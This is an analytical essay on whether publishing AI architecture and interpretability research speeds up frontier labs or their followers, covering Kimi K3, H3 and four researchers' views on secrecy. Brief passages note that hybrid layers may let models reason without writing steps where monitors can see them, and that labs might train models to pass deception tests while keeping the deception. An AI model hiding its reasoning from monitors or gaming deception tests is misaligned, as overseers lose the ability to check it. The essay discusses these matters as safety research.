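The general estimates are probably too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. The labs also have stronger models they haven't released. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind and probably six, and added that "the months are denser now." In Epoch's measurement, four months corresponded to about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

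It isn't clear whether followers are closing the gap. In hacking, the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for earlier open models, but Epoch's figure for the gap in general ability has risen slightly.

### What architecture papers contribute

Something other than computing power keeps followers this close. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.

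Published architecture research is part of the explanation. In Interconnects, Lambert traces KDA to Gated DeltaNet, introduced in late 2024, and notes that academics did much of the work on such layers. By mid-2026, Moonshot had used the idea in Kimi K3. The company says KDA, Attention Residuals and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, its model from a year earlier.

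That figure is an upper limit on the two designs' contribution, since it also includes gains from better data, better training recipes and more efficient use of the model's parameters. It is also about the usual rate of improvement. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 works out to about 2.5-fold a year. If the frontier labs improved at that rate too, K3's gain only kept Moonshot the same distance behind them.

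Olmo Hybrid gives a better idea of how much one architectural change helps, because its developers changed little else. A follower's effective computing power grows about tenfold a year if its computing power grows 4.1-fold, like that of notable models in general, and its methods improve 2.5-fold. At that pace, a 35% saving equals about 2.2 months of progress. That is substantial against a gap of four to seven months, but it applies only to a follower that would not otherwise have had the design.

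There are competing explanations for the rest. Lambert thinks that training on American models' outputs (distillation) contributed little to K3. Mowshowitz thinks it clearly contributed but explains far from all of the gains, many of which he attributes to the model's size. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* points out that K3 was much weaker at hacking and mathematics than its general scores suggested, which could be a sign of distillation.

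Yandex's experience suggests that using published designs takes work too. The company trained a series of test models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each to separate the effects of data, architecture and training settings. It found that a model's error on held-out text did not reliably predict its ranking on other tests. It also had to develop its own fix when activity in parts of the network grew unstable. The finished model beat its 2025 predecessor in mathematics and in reading long texts while using about a seventh as many parameters per token. Some of the improvement came from the training data, which Yandex had also rebuilt.

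Outside research may now favor open developers because outsiders can study their designs. Siems and colleagues could work out how to extend KDA because Moonshot had published the layer. They had funding from Swiss, German and European public bodies and ran experiments on publicly funded supercomputers in five European centers. If a frontier lab uses a secret layer with a similar weakness, no outsider can diagnose it, and a paper about KDA may not apply to that layer.

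### Scale and data centers

Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains grow with scale, which makes it less likely that published techniques will put smaller developers on equal terms with large labs. Suppose a new design makes training twice as efficient for a smaller developer and three times as efficient for a lab with ten times the computing power. If both learn of it from the same paper, the lab's effective advantage grows from tenfold to fifteenfold. But if the lab was already using the design in secret, its effective advantage was thirtyfold, and the paper halves it. The finding is a good objection to the claim that open research helps smaller developers more than large labs, but it doesn't show that smaller developers gain little from learning what the labs know.

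Not all of these developers are small. In June 2026, Moonshot was seeking $2 billion from investors at a valuation of about $30 billion (Chen, 2026, *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*). A design that helps only in very large models can still be useful to a company that trains one as large as K3, though not to a university group.

A new method can spread through the industry in months, but a very large data center takes a year or two to build. If a smaller developer found a much better architecture and raised the money to exploit it, larger labs could copy the design and run it on processors they already owned before the developer's new ones were running. A published technique can therefore help smaller developers reach a given capability sooner without making them the first to reach it.

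A better design makes the processors followers already have more productive, so they can benefit without waiting for new data centers. Lambert adds that Chinese developers have had fewer users to serve, which leaves more of their computing power for training.

### Whether followers speed up the leaders

If a paper helps only developers that are behind, it doesn't speed up AI as a whole unless those developers push the leading labs forward. They could do so by competing with the labs or by publishing work that the labs use.

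Competition has made followers faster. Chen reports that Chinese companies began releasing models more often after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored close to the best American models. Competition may also affect policy. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the White House adviser David Sacks argued after K3's release that the United States could not risk slowing its AI development with too much regulation. But Sacks could have made that argument after almost any Chinese success, and his argument doesn't show that a lab trained a model sooner.

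Competition can also slow the leaders down. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist." As Lambert explains it, cheap open models force the labs to accept smaller profits, which leaves them less to spend on the next model and makes it harder to raise money. Lambert agrees with the reasoning but expects the effect to be too weak to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming some of the world's most valuable companies.

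The evidence on profits is mixed. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay for access to hundreds of models. But closed models took 96% of the revenue there from May to September 2025. If that is still roughly true, open models handle a lot of traffic without taking much money from the labs, and Ball's effect is small. OpenRouter's users aren't typical customers, though, and a lab may have to lower its prices even for customers who never leave.

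Open developers' publications are a more direct route to the frontier. Moonshot paid to test KDA in a very large model, then released K3's parameters, a technical report, the low-level attention programs and tools for running agents. A lab that had ignored the original Gated DeltaNet paper in 2024 could see, about a year and a half later, that a related layer worked at that scale. That evidence raises *a*, the chance that the lab acts, in the calculation of time saved. An outside paper could therefore speed up frontier progress through a smaller developer, even if every frontier lab dismissed it at first.

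Epoch expects the labs to take useful ideas from open models, though outsiders can't tell whether any lab has adopted KDA. The labs would gain less from it if they already had something equivalent.

### Pace, numbers and power

Someone whose only worry is how soon the most capable AI arrives has little reason to object to a paper that helps only followers, unless competition or open publications then push the leaders forward. Ball's argument suggests that helping followers could slow the leaders instead.

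People who worry about how many developers have dangerous capabilities have more reason to object. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the richest developers usually reach such capabilities first and others follow later. The gap gives governments and companies time to prepare defenses, and anything that helps the followers shortens it. Epoch describes an example from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 per release.

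The danger an architecture paper adds here depends on what its readers do with it. The paper is useful mainly to the few companies that can train a large model. If one of them publishes its model's parameters, far more people gain access to the model, and the company can't withdraw the parameters. Many of those people still can't run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for running it has at least 64 AI processors. People without that hardware can rent access from a company that has it, but the company can refuse to serve them.

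People who fear that one or two companies will control very capable AI see the same spread as a benefit. Lambert thinks any single company would likely have trouble controlling such a technology safely, and welcomes open models because they give more people influence over it. But Lambert also calls the delay before open models catch up a "natural buffer" and would not want an open-weight model alone at the frontier. On this view, a paper that cuts followers' lag from eight months to six does some good, but one that put an open model in front would be dangerous.

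## Whether the same discount applies to the benefits

People who publish a limit because labs would soon find it anyway usually also hope that publishing it will make AI safer. But if a lab already knows what a paper contains, its safety team won't learn anything from it either. According to this symmetry objection, replaceability reduces a paper's benefits along with its harms, so it can't justify publishing something that would otherwise be harmful.

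Within the labs, the same discount mostly does apply to the benefits. Suppose a paper saves a lab S months, and each month saved does harm h by speeding up the lab's models and good b by helping its safety team. The net effect is S(b − h), and a smaller S brings that closer to zero without changing its sign. But the engineers and the safety team may not know the same things. Engineers who add recurrent layers to save memory may never tell the people who monitor the model's written reasoning that the model can now do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

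### Readers who can't see inside the labs

The objection fails for people who have no access to what the labs know. A forecaster may want to judge whether current designs will stall, and a regulator may want to know whether a developer's monitoring works. Neither can run a lab's experiments, and labs don't publish everything that would help. French-Owen, the former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. According to a LessWrong post, a former policy researcher there said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Many results about architectural limits identify problems without solving them.

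Take the finding that hybrids can do some long calculations without writing down the steps. Developers learn from it what recurrent layers are good for, and people who monitor written reasoning learn that they may catch less. The table adds two kinds of outside reader to the earlier examples of a frontier lab and a smaller developer. The inputs are guesses:

| Reader | Already knows | Acts on the paper | Mean time to learn it otherwise | Delay before use | Expected time saved | If another outsider would publish in 6 months on average |
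|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 60% | 20% | 3 years | 6 months | 2.4 months | 0.35 months |
| Smaller developer | 10% | 40% | 5 years | 12 months | 18 months | 1.6 months |
| Outside safety researcher | 20% | 30% | 5 years | 3 months | 14 months | 1.2 months |
| Regulator | 5% | 10% | 10 years | 12 months | 10 months | 0.5 months |

The labs' private knowledge reduces only the figure in the first row, but the discount in the last column applies to everyone. If another outsider would soon publish the same thing, the benefits are at least as replaceable as the harms. An author who excuses the harm because fifty other people are working on the problem can't also take full credit for the good.

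A month saved is worth more to some readers than to others. In experiments by Merrill's and Siems's groups, better state tracking barely changed performance on ordinary language, so probably only a small share of progress depends on this finding. If that share is 1%, saving 18 months speeds up the smaller developer by about five days, and saving 2.4 months speeds up the frontier lab by less than a day. In return, outside researchers could start checking whether their monitors work on hybrids about 14 months sooner. Anyone who thinks such monitoring matters would probably see that as a good trade.

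A fix for recall would be a worse trade-off. If 5% of progress depended on it, the smaller developer would gain 27 days, and the fix would be much less useful to a regulator.

### From induction heads to H3

The best-known case of safety-related research influencing an architecture began at Anthropic. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues published a study of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Marie Curie and the word "Marie" comes up again, an induction head helps the model predict "Curie." Olsson's team argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from the text in front of it. This is interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, which many safety researchers hope will reveal dangerous behavior.

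*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, December 2022) used the study to find out why state space models, a family of recurrent layers, predicted text less well than attention. In one test, a model had to recall the token that followed a special marker. In another, called associative recall, it read a list such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and had to answer 2, the value paired with a.

| Two-layer model | Recall after a marker | Associative recall |
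|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D, another state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

H3 is the layer that the team designed to pass these tests. It has a short memory for the last few tokens and a long memory that can last for the whole text, with multiplications that act as gates:

output = q × Long(Short(k) × v)

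For the letter a, let k and q be 1 when the current token is a and 0 otherwise, and let v be the current digit, or 0 for a letter. The short memory delays k by one token, so it supplies 1 when the model reads the 2, and 1 × 2 = 2 enters the long memory. At every later digit it supplies 0, so nothing else enters the long memory. At the final a, q is 1 and the layer outputs 2. Other parts of the layer can do the same for other letters.

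The repair also helped with real text. Among models with about 125 million parameters, the older Gated State Spaces had a perplexity of 24.0, H3 had 21.0 and a transformer had 20.6. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.) The new layer closed almost nine tenths of the gap to the transformer. But adding two layers of ordinary attention helped even more. It brought Gated State Spaces to 19.8 and H3 to 19.6, which cut H3's lead from 3.0 to 0.2. In a hybrid, then, the part of the design that owed most to Anthropic's study made little difference.

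A 2023 LessWrong post called H3 a real example of a danger that had until then been mostly theoretical. The writer did not expect H3 to speed up AI much, or this kind of architecture to become the state of the art, but took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously because of it. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability for improvements, but as far as Chan knew, none of those improvements had contributed to the best models or persisted as models grew. Chan added that a single one that did persist could have a very large effect, so the past failures were not very reassuring.

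Another commenter raised a version of the symmetry objection, arguing that people who defended interpretability because it had rarely improved capabilities should admit that it had improved alignment just as rarely. Someone else replied that anyone who doubts that interpretability is good enough to help with safety should also doubt that it is good enough to help with capabilities.

### What became of H3

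Parts of H3 have since reached some of the largest open-weight models. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made their layer by merging H3's block with the small network that processes each position in a transformer. Tri Dao was also one of H3's two lead authors. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) adds a short convolution to DeltaNet, which mixes each token with the few before it, and describes this as a generalization of H3's short memory. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) keeps the convolution. The version of Moonshot's KDA layer that *Stuck on "A"* (2026) reproduces from the company's published code also includes it, covering four tokens at a time.

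Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi K3 uses KDA. At release, K3 ranked third on a general index of model ability and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. NVIDIA followed the Mamba branch. It trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model that combines attention with Mamba layers, on 20 trillion tokens. In NVIDIA's tests, the model generated text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, but only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid.

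So the claim that no such advance had persisted at scale was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date. The short convolution still helps, since *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) found that both Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet predicted text worse without it.

It is much harder to say how much of this depended on Anthropic's study. Gu and Dao describe H3's short memory as a standard local convolution under another name, and someone else would probably have added one. They also tested which parts of their own design mattered, using a task in which the model must copy certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. H3's gates with an older kind of memory scored 57.0%. A new memory that selects what to keep based on each token's content scored 97.0% without gates and 99.7% with H3's gates. So most of the improvement on this task came from the new memory, which was Mamba's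 own idea. The H3 team also took its associative recall test from earlier work.

The tests may have had more influence than the layer. Gu and Dao trained small models on the induction task with texts of 256 tokens. Mamba solved it perfectly even at about a million tokens, while no other method got past twice the training length. Researchers are still working on the weakness that H3 was meant to fix. In October 2026, *Beyond State Capacity* examined why retrieval still breaks in Mamba.

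If hybrids would have arrived a year later without the study of induction heads, which is probably an overestimate, their developers would have been at most about four months behind during that year, by the measure applied to Olmo Hybrid. As far as outsiders can tell, those developers were mainly NVIDIA and Chinese companies. Anthropic, the frontier lab that discovered induction heads, did not need the publication to learn about them. H3 is therefore better evidence that a lab's publications help its followers than that outsiders' publications help the labs.

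### Four views on publishing

Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, wrote a joint post in 2023 on whether to publish interpretability research, partly because of the alarm over H3. They recommended deciding case by case. An author can send a finding to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where most readers care about safety, release it as a preprint or submit it to a conference. Each step reaches more people who will use it to build better models, and an author can't undo publication. Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few findings to account for most of the impact, and warned that five harmless publications don't show that the sixth will be harmless. Their advice assumes that replaceability varies widely and that authors, perhaps with help from senior colleagues, can roughly judge how replaceable a finding is.

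Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, supported interpretability research but wanted researchers to keep it private once it could significantly advance AI capabilities. Soares proposed a network of researchers at several organizations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to build more capable models. In 2023 Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such results and that secrecy would hinder its growth. This view makes sense if today's findings are replaceable or useless to labs but future ones won't be. It is hard to know when that changes, because outsiders can't see how far the labs have got.

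Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, went much further in 2024 and asked people to stop publishing ideas about AI, with few exceptions. Leake rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, because drawing attention to it can still help developers. Leake also rejected the excuse that a paper's effect would be small, because a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction. Leake is right about that, since a small S shrinks S(b − h) without changing its sign. But the conclusion also requires h to exceed b for nearly all research. Leake supports this mainly by arguing that the people building AI far outnumber those trying to make it safe, and that safety researchers have less need of one another's ideas.

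Ryan Greenblatt drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Suppose there are ten times as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, and the two groups are equally talented. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that work would go only about 10% faster. If they instead stopped publishing, their own progress might fall by half. The argument is strong for ordinary results but weaker for the rare idea that thousands of capabilities researchers have missed. It also assumes that secrecy would greatly slow safety research.

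In an opinion included in Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, opposed secrecy and "paralysis." Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, and thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build better models but not try to trace every indirect effect. In the H3 discussion, a commenter, apparently also Nanda, called significant barriers to sharing "toxic" to such a field and judged that this outweighed some gains in capabilities. This position treats most acceleration from interpretability as replaceable and the growth of the safety field as much less so. That is plausible for a young field with few researchers, but less so for the study of efficient architectures, which already has plenty of academics and commercial backing.

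Some of these people have since changed their minds, though mostly about other questions. In a 2024 reply to Leake, Chan reported having softened over the previous year but still thought people underestimate how hard it is to find an idea that helps capabilities a lot. Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability, a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking, was probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes a shift toward problems that researchers can test on today's models. If he is right, trying to understand everything about a model has a lower expected benefit, but it is also less likely to reveal how to build a much better one. Neither Soares nor Leake seems to have publicly abandoned the case for secrecy.

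### From speculation to tested remedies

In another reply to Leake, Leo Gao, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, argued that ideas are worth little on their own and that the valuable part is knowing which ones are correct. By that standard, informal speculation is of little use to labs or regulators. Since it mainly affects what people focus on, its author should ask whether it would be good for more people to work on the problem, rather than whether labs already have the idea.

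Impossibility proofs often have the best balance of benefit to harm. Outsiders can check them without a lab's cooperation, and a lab that wants the same theorem can increasingly get it from its own models. Authors should state the assumptions where a nonspecialist will see them, because a regulator could otherwise apply a theorem about transformers to a hybrid architecture it doesn't cover. Making the assumptions prominent gives developers little extra help, since specialists would find them in the proof anyway.

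An experiment that finds models fail at a task gives forecasters a measurement and developers a target. H3 shows how productive such a target can be. Hobbhahn and Chan worried about a related problem, that companies might train models to pass published tests for deception without removing the deception. Authors can preserve the measurement for later models by publishing their results but keeping some of the test questions private.

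Estimating replaceability matters most for diagnoses, because a correct one can save a developer a long search. Outsiders also have good reason to want a diagnosis, since a failure caused by poor training may disappear in the next model, while one caused by the architecture may last until someone redesigns it. If a simple test exposes the cause, as with recall, labs have probably found it already, and publication mainly informs everyone else. The case for circulating a diagnosis privately first is stronger when it surprises experienced colleagues.

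When a paper tests a remedy for an architectural limit, the benefits and harms come from different parts of the paper. A regulator or forecaster needs to know that a fix exists, how much it helps and whether it makes the model harder to monitor. A developer also wants the formula, the code and the training settings. An author can publish the measurements and withhold those details, which keeps much of the benefit for outsiders and gives developers less to copy.

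But if a paper holds back the recipe, other researchers can't check the result, and the news that something works can be enough to start others looking, as it was with o1. Withholding is also pointless if the recipe is to double one term and the paper explains the failure well enough for readers to guess the rest. Even when withholding works, it delays developers only until someone else publishes the recipe. That could take years for a problem that only a few safety researchers study, but probably months for a more efficient way to process long texts.
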